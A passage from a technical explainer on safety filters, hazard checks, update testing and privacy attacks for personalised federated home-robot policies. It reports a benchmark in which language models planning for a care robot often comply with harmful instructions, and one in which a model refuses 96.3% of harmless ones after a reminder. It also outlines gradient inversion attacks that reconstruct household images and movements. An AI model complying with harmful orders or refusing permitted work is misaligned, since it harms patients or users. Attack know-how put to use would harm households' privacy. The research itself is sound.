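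The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. If the policy outputs a velocity of 0.5 m/s towards the person and 0.2 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.3 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the policy had output only 0.2 m/s towards the person, the filter would change nothing.

The multiplier $\alpha$ determines how late the arm brakes. With $\alpha$ at 4, the same arm could approach at 1.2 m/s from 0.8 m away, but it would have to brake at 4.8 m/s². An arm that can only brake at 1 m/s² would come closer than the minimum distance, so the maker has to choose an $\alpha$ that suits the arm's braking ability.

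A filter keeps a robot from doing harm but doesn't make it competent. It would have kept both wheeled robots from hitting the table when their averaged policy drove them straight at it, but it would have left them stopped in front of it.

### What a user may change

The maker can let users raise the filter's distance above the floor but not lower it below the floor. If the user asks for a distance $d_{\text{user}}$, the filter uses the larger of $d_{\text{user}}$ and the floor.

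| Setting | Maker's limit | A user may choose | The filter refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people | at least 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.3 m |
| Multiplier $\alpha$ | at most 1 per second | 0.5 per second | 2 per second |

If the toddler's parents choose 1.0 m, the arm slows to 0.3 m/s at 1.3 m from the child. The same rule can apply to preferences the robot learns. If months of impatient feedback push the wheelchair user's stored setting down to 0.3 m, the filter still applies 0.5 m.

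She still needs the arm to reach her lap. The maker could keep a minimum distance of 0.5 m around the head and set a smaller one around the hands and lap, with a lower top speed, for handovers she has asked for. She could not reduce the smaller distance either. This relies on the camera to tell body parts and people apart. When her nephew visits, his face is at the height of her lap, so a camera error could let the arm get too close to it.

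Setting the minimum distance too high can also cause problems. If two people stand 1.2 m apart with the arm between them, a minimum of 0.5 m from each leaves the arm a strip 0.2 m wide. At 0.7 m, the arm has no permitted position, and the filter's equations have no solution. The maker therefore needs to cap the minimum distance and decide what the arm does when every action breaks a rule. Stopping is the obvious choice, but it may be unsafe if the arm is holding a hot pan above someone's legs.

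### When the person moves or the camera misses them

The closing speed depends on how both the arm and the person move. Suppose the arm is 0.8 m away and approaching as fast as the filter allows when the person starts walking towards it at 1 m/s. If the filter assumes she is standing still, it lets the arm keep approaching, and after about a quarter of a second the distance falls below the minimum. The arm then backs away, but too slowly, and touches her a little under a second after she set off, even though it obeyed the filter throughout.

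*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Ames, 2016) gives conditions under which a filter keeps the system inside a relaxed version of the safe set despite disturbances. In this example, the minimum distance shrinks by the person's speed divided by $\alpha$. If she drifts forward at 0.1 m/s, the arm still keeps 0.4 m away. At walking speed, the relaxed minimum is below zero, so it gives her no protection.

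A filter that measures her speed can do better, but it would have to make the arm retreat at 0.7 m/s. An arm bolted to a worktop soon runs out of room, and there may be someone behind it. A maker can reasonably promise that the arm will not move to within 0.5 m of a person, but not that people will always stay at least 0.5 m from the arm.

Any error in the distance estimate causes an error in the speed limit. If the camera overestimates the person's distance by 0.1 m, the arm settles 0.4 m from her, and if the camera fails to detect her, there is no speed limit.

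In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first filter of this kind for a VLA. A vision-language model names the one obstacle in the scene most likely to get in the way, a detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras supply its position. The filter encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids and keeps the two apart. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracked the obstacle as it moved. Both papers used π0.5 as the policy.

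| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Tasks completed without filter | Tasks completed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulation, still obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Agarwal, simulation, still and moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

In the simulated tests, a collision means that the obstacle shifted by more than 1 mm. Among attempts in which the robot touched the obstacle, Agarwal's filter reduced the collision rate from 53.9% to 13.2%.

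Hu and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the robot's hand from hitting the obstacle under ideal conditions, including accurate perception. Agarwal states that the barrier conditions keep the modelled arm safe under standard assumptions, such as a stationary hazard, but treats the drop in collisions as an experimental result because the working system does not meet those assumptions. Both recorded collisions in more than a quarter of simulated attempts. Hu and colleagues attribute theirs mainly to perception errors. The system sometimes named the wrong obstacle, misplaced it, or underestimated its size by trimming away too many depth points. Their ellipsoid also covered only the hand, so the rest of the arm could hit things. Naming one obstacle would also not be enough in a kitchen with two children.

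Agarwal measured how better perception would affect collisions. When the obstacle moved 30 cm and stopped, the policy alone hit it in 46.0% of attempts. The filter reduced this to 30.3% when it used only the obstacle's starting position, and to 22.4% when it tracked the movement. With perfect knowledge of the obstacle's shape and motion, which no real robot has, the rate was still 18.4%. In six of 624 attempts, the filter guarded the wrong object because the model had supplied a plausible but incorrect name.

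Those obstacles moved at 5 cm/s, about a twentieth of walking speed, and none of them was a person. The system updated the obstacle's position every quarter of a second, during which a walking person covers about 25 cm. It also rejected any jump in position that looked too large to be real. The most serious problem for home use is that when the filter's equations had no solution, the system carried out the policy's original action and logged the event, whereas a household robot would need to block that action by default.

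Filtering can also move the robot into situations that the policy handles badly. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle sometimes lifted the arm to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. A personalised policy may be more prone to this because it was trained on a narrower range of movements.

The filter needs little computation. Agarwal's took about 2 milliseconds per step on a laptop processor, compared with 177 milliseconds for each call to the policy. It can therefore run on the robot without a network connection, and no image has to leave the home.

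### Limits for each robot body

A handover ends in near-contact, where a distance rule is of little use. The robot then needs limits on force, speed and workspace, and these differ between robots. If the elbow motor can exert 10 newton-metres, a forearm half a metre long can push with 20 newtons at the hand, and a forearm half that length can push with 40. At 0.3 m/s, a moving mass of 10 kg carries five times the kinetic energy of a 2 kg mass.

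The same policy output can produce different motion on different robots. In Hu and colleagues' simulated arm, a command of 1 produces a speed of 0.2 m/s, but an arm whose controller multiplied commands by 0.5 would move at 0.5 m/s. Each robot's own controller should therefore enforce the limits after converting the command into motion.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Embodied Intelligence in 6G*, propose a further check, in which the server would project the combined update for each type of robot body onto that body's joint, workspace, speed and torque limits before sending it out. Their system, FedMVLA, already averages the part of the model that produces actions only among robots with the same body. In a simulation with 16 clients and four types of arm, updates to this part had a similarity of about 0.6 within a type and near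 zero across types.

Projecting a policy onto a set of limits means replacing it with the nearest policy that respects them. This is easy for a policy with one weight. If the arm's approach speed is $w$ times its distance from the target, and it must never exceed 0.3 m/s within a metre, then $w$ can be at most 0.3. If averaging produces 0.4, the server sends 0.3. In FedMVLA, the trainable part of the action module alone has 300,000 parameters, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of them keep the torque within bounds. Ebrahimi and colleagues' permitted sets have the same problem.

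A server could approximate the projection by running the new model on a library of test situations and shrinking the update until no output exceeds a limit. This check would cover only the situations in the library, and the most informative situations occur in homes whose recordings the server does not have. Liu and colleagues list the idea as future work and did not test it.

The robot's own controller can enforce the same limits on every action, so server-side projection would add little as a final safeguard. It could still help earlier by catching an update that would make every arm in the fleet push against its limits. Because projection works on the combined update, the server would not need to inspect any single home's contribution.

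### Hazards that distance cannot measure

A robot arm can hand someone the wrong medicine while respecting every limit on distance, speed and force. *RedVLA* (2026) describes simpler mistakes of this kind. A robot told to put cream cheese in a basket picked up the knife lying on top of it and delivered the knife instead. Another, told to put a bowl on the stove, grasped a knife resting on the rim and carried it through the rest of the task.

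*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) addresses spilling the contents of a bag, a hazard that depends partly on geometry and partly on what the object is. Its filter learns the barrier from a model that predicts what the camera will see. On a real robot, the unfiltered policy lifted the bag and spilled its contents every time. An older type of filter, which takes over near the edge of the safe set, lifted the bag least but allowed little movement along the table. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier work that uses barriers to enforce limits that depend on what objects are. A proof about barrier functions in general does not show that a learned barrier is correct, because that depends on its training.

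In medicine, a language model that plans a robot's steps can fail to refuse a dangerous one. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 language models 270 harmful instructions for a robot in a simulated patient room, such as giving patient A the medication labelled for patient B. On average, the models' responses broke medical ethics in 54.4% of cases, ranging from 6.3% to 98.1% across models.

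The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with openly released weights. Among the open models, smaller ones tended to do worse, which matters because a home robot has limited computing power. Further training on medical text did not reliably help, since only 7 of 14 medical models were safer than the models they came from. Adding a reminder to act responsibly lowered the rate for the 17 worst models from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made one medical model refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

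These models produced plans that another language model judged and no robot carried out. The instructions also stated the problem explicitly. At home, the more likely accident is that the user asks for her tablets and the arm picks up her carer's. A model that refuses harmful orders would not prevent this, because the order itself is harmless.

A written rule can catch that mistake. The arm reads the label and lets go only if the name and the medicine are on the user's list. The rule is predictable, and a pharmacist could check it, but someone has to write one for each hazard. With 200 kinds of object in a home, there are 19,900 pairs that might be dangerous together. *HomeGuard* (2026) argues that rule-based systems struggle in cluttered homes both for this reason and because their descriptions of the scene are unreliable.

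Model-based checks use a model's judgement instead of the written list. *EMBGuard* (2026) trains a model to judge from an image whether a proposed action is risky, name the type of risk and describe the hazard. The training set has 15,100 image-action pairs drawn from 2,400 invented scenarios in seven risk categories.

*RoboSafe* (2025) combines the two approaches by having a model write rules that run as code. Before each action, the system checks whether the action is dangerous in the current scene, such as switching on a microwave with a metal fork inside, and blocks it if so. It also checks the recent sequence of steps against three kinds of rules. The first requires an earlier step, such as taking the fork out before switching on the microwave. The second requires a later step, such as switching off the stove within two steps of switching it on. The third requires one step to follow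 another immediately. If the sequence breaks a rule, the system inserts the missing step. For medicine, a rule could require the robot to read the label before any handover.

In a simulated home, with three different planning agents, *RoboSafe* reports 36.8% fewer hazardous actions than the leading earlier defences and almost no loss of ordinary performance. The rules run exactly as written, but they still depend on a model to identify what is in the picture. If the model misreads the label, the code will approve the wrong tablets. The system also stores scenes, instructions and recent actions as lessons for later, and this record of the household would need the same protection as the recordings.

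False alarms would be a practical problem for all these checks. Suppose the arm picks up the wrong medicine once in 1,000 handovers, and the check catches 95% of these errors but also stops 2% of correct handovers. Over 1,000 handovers, the check would raise about 21 alarms, and about 20 of them would be false. After that many false alarms, a user may well override the next one. For the few hazards that matter most, a narrow rule with a label scanner is probably better than a general judge.

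### A thousand untested combinations

Filters and checks act on single actions, so they can miss an update that makes the robot worse without breaking any rule. Personalisation makes such updates harder to test for. The maker can test a new shared model before releasing it, but each robot combines that model with a local part trained with the old one. In a fleet of 1,000 homes, each release creates 1,000 untested combinations. If the local parts stay private, the maker cannot test these combinations at all.

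Suppose the old shared model delivers objects at a height of 90 cm, and the wheelchair user's local part lowers this by 30 cm, to her lap at 60 cm. Many other users also prefer lower deliveries, so the next shared model delivers at 75 cm. Each part is fine by itself, but together they deliver at 45 cm, into her shins. A rule that keeps the robot a minimum distance from her head would not prevent the collision, although a force limit would make it gentler.

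The filter limits the damage from a bad update only if the update doesn't change the filter. If the filter detects people using the same vision encoder as the policy, a new encoder changes both at once, and a fault in it could make the arm move less cautiously and also cause the filter to miss people. It is safer to give the filter its own perception model that is updated separately and rarely.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity, standards or ethics.

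### Shadow mode

Borazjani and colleagues propose that each robot test an update in its own home before acting on it. In the wheelchair user's home, this could work as follows:

1. The arm downloads the new shared model and joins it to a copy of her local part. The old combination stays in control.
2. Whenever the arm has to act, both combinations receive the same images and instruction. The arm carries out only the old one's action.
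3. The arm compares the two proposed actions and flags large differences, such as a delivery point 15 cm lower.
4. It notes how she reacts. If she corrects the old model's movement and the new model had already proposed something closer to her correction, that counts in the new model's favour.
5. After enough attempts without a serious flag, the new combination takes over. Otherwise the arm keeps the old one and can report a count of flags to the maker without sending any recordings.

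The robot could also pass the new model's proposals through the safety filter without carrying them out, and count how often the filter would have intervened. A sharp rise in that count would be a warning even if each difference was small.

Borazjani and colleagues suggest running the comparison only in sensitive situations, such as when people share the space, which would also save computing power. On Agarwal's laptop, one call to the policy takes 177 ms and covers half a second of movement, so two policies would take about 355 ms of every 500. Alternatively, the arm could store the day's images and run the new model on them overnight, since that model doesn't control the arm during the comparison.

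The main objection to shadow mode is that it never shows the consequences of actions the robot did not take. Suppose the new model would release a glass half a second earlier than the old one. The old model still controls the gripper, so nothing spills and the log shows only a small difference in timing. Shadow mode also hides how small errors build up. A new model that steers the arm 1 cm too far left at every step would be 30 cm off course after 30 steps, but because the old model moves the arm, the log shows only 30 differences of 1 cm.

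A large difference does not prove harm either, because an update must sometimes disagree with the old model to improve on it. A strict threshold would block improvements, and a loose one would let the early release through.

Shadow mode can also miss rare hazards. At 20 attempts a day, 300 attempts take 15 days. If none of them produces a serious flag, we can be 95% confident that such flags occur in fewer than 1% of attempts. The whole fleet meets rare hazards far more often than one home does, but each home tests a different combination, so pooled results are better evidence about the shared part than about what will happen in her kitchen. Borazjani and colleagues did not test shadow mode.

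### Digital twins, staged release and rollback

Borazjani and colleagues suggest a digital twin as an alternative. This is a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings, where the new model can act and its actions have effects without hurting anyone. In the twin, the arm that steers 1 cm too far left would drift the full 30 cm, and the delivery at 45 cm would hit a simulated leg.

The twin's usefulness depends on how accurately it models people. It would need to reproduce how slowly this user's grip closes before it could show the glass falling, and how a toddler moves before it could show anything about the other home. Li and colleagues point out that a robot can do well on benchmarks and still be unsafe in a household, where a plausible-looking action can be physically wrong. A twin is also a detailed record of someone's home and habits, so it should stay on the robot, which may not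 be powerful enough to run it.

After these tests, a maker can limit the remaining risk by releasing the update to a few homes first. Suppose the new model causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, and each arm makes 20 attempts a day. Updating 1,000 arms together would lead to about 20 accidents on the first day. Ten arms would make 1,400 attempts in a week, with a 75% chance of at least one accident. If that stage missed the fault, a second stage of 100 arms would have about 14 accidents in a week. The maker still needs to learn about the accidents, through a report from the robot or a call from the user.

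Staged release works less well for faults that affect only some users. If 20 of the 1,000 homes have a wheelchair user, there is an 82% chance that ten homes picked at random include none of them. The maker could pick homes to cover different needs, but it would then have to know who uses a wheelchair. Asking for volunteers avoids secret profiling and partly addresses the ethical problem that the first homes carry most of the risk. Toddlers cannot volunteer, so there is good reason to update homes with toddlers last.

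The release can also proceed in stages inside each home. The new model might first move soft objects in an empty room at half speed, then work with people present, and only then do handovers. During these stages the model's own actions have real consequences for the first time, and the filter and force limits are still in place.

If something goes wrong, the robot can return to its previous version. Borazjani and colleagues list the ability to undo local adaptations safely as an advantage of building the model from separate modules. The robot has to restore shared and local parts from the same version. Suppose the wheelchair user's arm has spent two weeks with the new shared model, and its local part has learned to lower deliveries by 15 cm instead of 30 to reach her lap. If the maker restores only the old shared model, which delivers at 90 cm, the arm will bring her cup to 75 cm, 15 cm above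 her lap. Restoring both parts brings the cup back to 60 cm, but the arm loses whatever else it learned in those two weeks.

Withdrawing a shared model also creates a problem for the server. If the maker withdraws the model after three rounds, every update from those rounds started from the faulty version. Discarding the updates loses what 1,000 homes contributed, but keeping them may bring the fault back. The old version may also have a known danger that the new one fixed. In that case, the safest response may be to restore the old version with tighter filter limits until a corrected update is ready.

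## How much privacy does federated training give, and what does more cost?

The maker of the 1,000 arms, or someone who breaks into its server, could learn about the homes from the updates their robots send. What they could learn depends on how the robots train and what they do to an update before sending it. Adding noise hides more but makes the robots worse at their tasks.

### Why an update carries information

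Training changes a model's parameters in proportion to the input it received. For example, suppose a single unit multiplies three pixels by three weights and adds up the results. If the pixels have brightness 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the output is too high by 2, and the training step is 0.1, then training lowers the weights by 0.18, 0.02 and 0.10. These changes are a scaled copy of the pixels, so anyone who sees them can tell that the first pixel was nine times as bright as the second.

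A real policy has many layers, and its update adds together the effects of many images. Suppose a home trains on 500 trajectories of 100 images each, at 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. Those images contain about 7.5 billion values. An update of 8.5 million numbers, the size in Liu and colleagues' FedMVLA, has about one number for every 900 values, so it cannot determine them all. But one recognisable frame may be enough to embarrass someone, and an attacker who already knows what kitchens look like has far fewer possibilities to consider.

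Gradient inversion reconstructs private training data from the updates a client sends. The attacker generally looks for images and actions that would have produced the same update. Different images can produce nearly the same update, so a reconstruction can match it and still be wrong, for example by showing parts of the room in the wrong places.

### Reconstructing what a robot saw

Li, Ding and Zhao (2023), in *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, demonstrated what they say was the first gradient inversion on robots that learn by trial and error. Their simulated robot moved through 120 room layouts to get a better view of a given object. They reconstructed the camera image, the depth image, the object's position and the robot's action from the gradient, the direction in which training would change the parameters, computed for one moment at a time.

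Image quality is usually measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB), where higher is better. At 20 dB, a typical pixel is off by about a tenth of the full brightness range. The reconstructed colour images averaged 21.0 dB for one learning algorithm and 17.1 dB for another. When the robot had only a depth camera, the reconstructed depth images were more accurate, at 26.5 and 37.2 dB, so replacing colour cameras with depth sensors would not hide the size and shape of a room. The attack also identified the action correctly in all 240 samples. Li and colleagues used untrained networks and acknowledged that the attack worked well only when each gradient was computed from very few samples.

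A robot's observations come in order, and consecutive images show nearly the same scene. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, an attack that uses this order and similarity. The target was a simulated robot that navigated to a point in a room by choosing among five moves, such as going forward 25 cm or turning 15 degrees. From the gradients alone, TRACE reconstructed the sequences of camera images and moves.

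In 12 rooms the attacker had never seen, the images averaged 18.8 dB and TRACE recovered every move correctly. Two older attacks, which work on each image separately, reached 5.5 and 8.7 dB and took over 30 seconds per image, compared with 4.5 milliseconds for TRACE. A newer single-image attack reached 16.8 dB and also recovered every move, so most of the leak does not depend on the sequence. The sequence does make the images clearer. A reduced version of TRACE reached 12.9 dB with one step, 18.7 dB with eight and 20.3 dB with 64.

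The moves are easier to recover than the images because training either raises the probability of the chosen move and lowers the others, or does the reverse, and this leaves a distinctive pattern in the gradient. Bhujel and colleagues prove that the move can be recovered exactly under certain conditions. One is that the robot's policy doesn't already give any move a probability of 1. If it did, training would have nothing left to adjust.

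The record of a home robot's movements may reveal more than its images. It could show when someone goes to the bathroom at night, or that the robot's arm always stops at lap height.

The attack depends on several assumptions:

- The server follows the training procedure but is curious about what it receives.
- It knows the model and the learning rule, which a robot's maker would.
- It has similar trajectories of its own on which to prepare the attack. Bhujel and colleagues used 108 simulated rooms.
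- It receives a separate gradient for every step, in order.
- The robots do not use secure aggregation, which would show the server only the sum of many homes' updates.

Only the last two would be unusual for a manufacturer running a fleet of robots. Robots can train together by sharing a gradient at every step, but the federated averaging described earlier sends one update after a long stretch of local training.

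### What an ordinary round gives away

Bhujel and colleagues averaged the gradients of four or eight consecutive steps, which is slightly closer to ordinary practice. The attacker tried to reconstruct the last image in each window and the mix of the five moves. The table shows results for attackers trained directly on the averaged gradients. The move error is the share of reconstructed moves that would have to change to match the true mix.

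| Steps averaged | Image quality | Error in the mix of moves | Error from guessing equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.0 dB | 29.6% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 16.0 dB | 26.8% | 30.4% |

Image quality fell only a little. The attacker's advantage over guessing the moves fell from 31% to 12%, and the attacker could no longer recover the order of the moves. The four-step and eight-step runs also had different amounts of training data, so window length does not explain the whole difference.

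A round of federated learning on a robot arm would average far more than eight steps. If each of a home's 500 trajectories has 100 images and the robot trains on 32 at a time, five passes through the data take about 7,800 steps. The robot normally shuffles the images, and its parameters change during training. A full round probably hides the order of events much better than eight steps do, but nobody has measured by how much. Bhujel and colleagues did not test shuffling, several passes or secure aggregation. They write that receiving an agent's policy gradients is nearly equivalent to receiving its raw sensor stream. Their results support that for step-by-step gradients, but not for updates from a whole round.

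Their targets also differ from a home robot's policy. These models had 0.5 to 2.4 million parameters, learned from rewards and chose among five or ten moves. A VLA has billions of parameters, usually learns from demonstrations and often produces continuous movements, which Bhujel and colleagues leave to future work. Attacks designed for image classification also do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, according to *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), because they may reconstruct a physically impossible sequence of events.

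*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the risk is smaller than it looks. It tested attacks by a curious server on modern image classifiers and object detectors, and found reconstruction improbable in realistic configurations, even when an update came from a single image. Of three object detectors, only the smallest became vulnerable, and only when clients trained it in inference mode. More complex models were more resistant.

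However, Valadi and colleagues excluded attackers who had learned beforehand what the private data look like. They say that such attacks can be considerably stronger, but that a server in a privacy-sensitive federation may lack this knowledge. A robot maker probably has it, because it has its own test kitchens and simulators. TRACE learns from similar data in advance, so the results of Valadi and colleagues do not refute it.

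*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) tested how well sending only a compact adapter, which means sending fewer numbers, protects training images. It used image models with LoRA adapters, which several of the robot systems also use. The smaller update made reconstruction harder, but a server that had also chosen some details of the model's design recovered much of the lost quality, improving reconstructions by 10.1 dB on small images of everyday objects and 7.8 dB on faces. Assuming that the server controls the design is realistic for a fleet, because the maker designs the robot's model anyway. The main tests used one image and one training step.

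Sharing only some modules is not a reliable defence either. When Bhujel and colleagues gave the attacker only the image-processing layers, it still recovered every move and reconstructed the images almost as well as before. With only the output layers, image quality fell to 14.1 dB, but the attacker still recovered 99.6% of the moves. Keeping only the largest tenth of the values in each gradient, as a robot might do to save bandwidth, barely affected the attack. Miao and colleagues attribute FedVLA's privacy to distributed training itself. FedVLA keeps its image-processing stem and action head local, but on this evidence the trunk that each robot uploads could still carry information about images and moves.

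Repeated training rounds may also help an attacker. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites work on leakage that accumulates over several rounds. The wheelchair user's kitchen is the same in every round, so details that are unclear in one update might become clearer over 50 updates.

Such uncertainty can stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended. The authority has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided the specific risks are assessed.

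### Clipping, noise and secure aggregation

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on guessing which attacks will work. It limits how much any one record can change what the robot releases. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the randomised procedure that turns data into an update. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

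$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases outside the main bound. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular recording was in the training data. Leaving $\delta$ aside, at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the update can raise that chance to at most 62%. The maximum is 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.995% at $\varepsilon = 10$, where the bound guarantees almost no protection.

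The robot first clips each contribution, shrinking it if it is longer than a fixed limit. It then adds random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The noise is scaled to the limit because it has to be large enough to hide the biggest contribution that clipping allows.

In the earlier example, training moved one parameter by −0.1 in the couple's home, +0.1 in the toddler's and +1.0 in the wheelchair user's. Clipping each change to a limit of 0.5 reduces hers to 0.5 and leaves the others the same. If each robot then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the server might receive 0.4 from any of them and could not tell whose home was unusual. Averaged over 1,000 homes, the noise shrinks to about 0.016, which is negligible. But if the 20 wheelchair users' arms share a separate model, the remaining noise is 0.11, seven times as much. Clipping has also removed half of the change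 that made her update useful. Privacy protection therefore does the most harm to the homes that would benefit most from sharing with similar homes.

Secure aggregation protects updates without making them less accurate. Each pair of robots agrees on a secret random number, which one robot adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose the couple's arm and the toddler family's arm agree on 5, the couple's arm and the wheelchair user's arm agree on 2, and the toddler family's arm and the wheelchair user's arm agree on 3. The three arms send 6.9, −1.9 and −4.0. Each number is meaningless alone, but they add up to 1.0, which is also the sum of the real changes. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and must handle robots that drop out partway through.

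The server still learns the sum, which reveals a lot when there are only three homes. If the maker knows that a typical change is about 0.1, a sum of 1.0 shows that at least one home is unusual. Secure aggregation also doesn't protect information in the finished model, which every home receives. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies how an attacker can use a trained model to work out whether a particular recording was in its training data.

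| Measure | What the maker's server can still see | What someone with the finished model can still look for |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | Every home's update | Traces of any home's data |
| Secure aggregation | The sum of the updates | Traces of any home's data |
| Noise that the server adds after averaging | Every home's update | Traces, up to the limit that ε sets |
| Noise that each robot adds before sending | Noisy updates, up to the limit that ε sets | Traces, up to the limit that ε sets |
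| Keeping a part at home | Nothing from that part directly | Nothing from that part directly |

Secure aggregation lets each robot add less noise. If the server can see each update, each of 1,000 robots has to add enough noise to hide itself, say with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the sum then has a standard deviation of about 32. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, so each robot can add noise of about 0.03, which gives a total of 1. This relies on most robots adding their share. Secure aggregation also prevents the maker from checking any single home's update for faults.

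### What noise costs a robot arm

Liu and colleagues measured how much privacy noise lowers a VLA's success rate in a simulation with 16 clients, each with 500 trajectories of tasks such as stacking and opening drawers. FedMVLA trains a small portion of the policy's vision (4.0 million parameters), language (4.2 million) and action (0.3 million) components. Without privacy noise, FedMVLA succeeded in 84.8% of attempts.

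Adding noise of the same relative strength to one part of the model at a time lowered the success rate by 1.1 percentage points for the language part, 9.6 points for the vision part and 16.0 points for the action part. The action part was by far the smallest, but its errors go straight into the movement of the hand. In a separate test, storing the action part less precisely moved the hand by only 0.87 mm per step but lowered the success rate by 10.8 points.

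Liu and colleagues therefore divided a single privacy budget unequally. At a total ε of 1, the action part received 61% of the budget, vision 31% and language 8%. A larger share means less noise. If the shares simply add up, which simplifies their accounting, the action updates could multiply someone's odds of guessing that a trajectory was in the data by up to 1.84, the vision updates by 1.36 and the language updates by 1.08. The combined limit is about 2.7, however the budget is divided.

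| Division of the budget at ε = 0.5 | Task success |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 35.6% |
| By how sensitive each part is | 58.1% |
| By sensitivity and tolerance of noise | 72.7% |
| No privacy noise | 84.8% |

The careful division recovered 37 points without weakening the overall privacy guarantee, but the arm still failed in 27% of attempts instead of 15%. In a home, some of those extra failures would be dropped cups. The study measured task completion but not collisions or excessive force, so it does not show whether noise also makes an arm more dangerous.

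The result for sensitivity alone is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues rate action as the most sensitive part, so it would seem to need the most noise, but they found in testing that noise does the most damage there. This division should then have done worse than equal shares, but it did much better. They do not explain how they set the noise under this division.

Part of FedMVLA's saving comes from sending some parts of the model less often, since each release uses up some of the privacy budget. It sends the action part every round, the vision part every fifth round and the language part every tenth, which makes 100, 20 and 10 releases over 100 rounds. If the maker of a home robot that learns for ten years planned the noise for only 100 weekly rounds, the budget would run out after about two years, and the maker would have to stop collecting updates or accept a weaker guarantee.

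Releasing information only once avoids this. Ngong, Reza and Near (2026), in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, condensed hundreds of examples into one summary for a vision-language model and added noise to it once, so the model could reuse it any number of times without further privacy loss. On questions about photographs, the model scored 50% at ε = 1, compared with 55% without privacy and 35% with no examples. Nobody has tried this on a robot arm, where a summary would probably help more with recognising objects than with moving them.

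### Which part needs the most protection?

Borazjani and colleagues proposed, but did not test, adding different amounts of noise to different modules. The noise would be stronger on encoders that capture general features and on frequently used experts for sensitive tasks, and weaker on task heads and rarely used experts, which they say pose lower privacy risks.

Both proposals protect the robot's outputs lightly. Borazjani and colleagues do so because they regard the task heads as less revealing. Liu and colleagues regard the action part as the most revealing, because movements can reflect someone's physical behaviour and health, but they still give it a large privacy budget because it tolerates noise poorly.

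The evidence on risk favours Liu and colleagues. TRACE recovered almost every move from the output layers alone, although the pictures it recovered were much worse. The wheelchair user's arm learns to stop at lap height and to hold a glass for three seconds while her grip closes, and much of that would end up in the action part of the model. A leaked action update could therefore reveal her disability, while a leaked vision update might show that there is a blue mug in her kitchen.

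Rarely used experts may also need more protection than Borazjani and colleagues suggest. If only the 20 wheelchair users' arms activate an expert, an update to that expert identifies those homes. An update to a module that 900 homes use would reveal much less about any one of them.

FedMVLA also protects the action part with secure aggregation among arms of the same type. But with 16 clients and four types of arm, each group has only four clients if they divide evenly, and a sum of four updates does not hide one unusual home very well. Liu and colleagues say that secure aggregation complements the formal guarantee but does not replace it. They did not run an attack on their system, so the remaining leakage is unknown.

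Bhujel and colleagues tested noise against an attack, TRACE, by clipping gradients and adding noise at ε = 10, 5 and 1. At every level, TRACE identified the robot's moves about as often as random guessing among five options would, and the quality of the images it recovered fell to about 12 dB. Even the weakest guarantee, ε = 10, was therefore enough against this attacker. However, the attacker had been prepared on gradients without noise, and one prepared on noisy gradients might do better. Bhujel and colleagues did not measure how well the robot could still navigate, so their study covers the privacy side of the trade-off and FedMVLA's covers the performance side.

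### One trajectory or a whole household

A privacy guarantee applies to a particular unit of data, which in FedMVLA is one trajectory. Anyone who studies the updates will have difficulty telling whether a given task attempt was in the data. This is useful for a one-off event, such as a friend appearing in a single recording.

The wheelchair user's most private information, her wheelchair and her reach, appears in nearly all 500 of her recordings. If one is removed, the rest still show it, so an update can reveal that she uses a wheelchair and still satisfy the guarantee.

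The guarantee does extend to groups of records, but it weakens quickly. In general, a procedure that protects one record at $\varepsilon$ protects $k$ records together at

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

At ε = 0.5, a household with 500 trajectories gets an ε of 250. The limit on how far someone's odds can shift is then $e^{250}$, a number with 109 digits. FedMVLA's δ of 0.00001 grows even faster and passes 1 at 19 trajectories, which an arm making 20 attempts a day reaches on its first day. From that point, the bound gives no guarantee.

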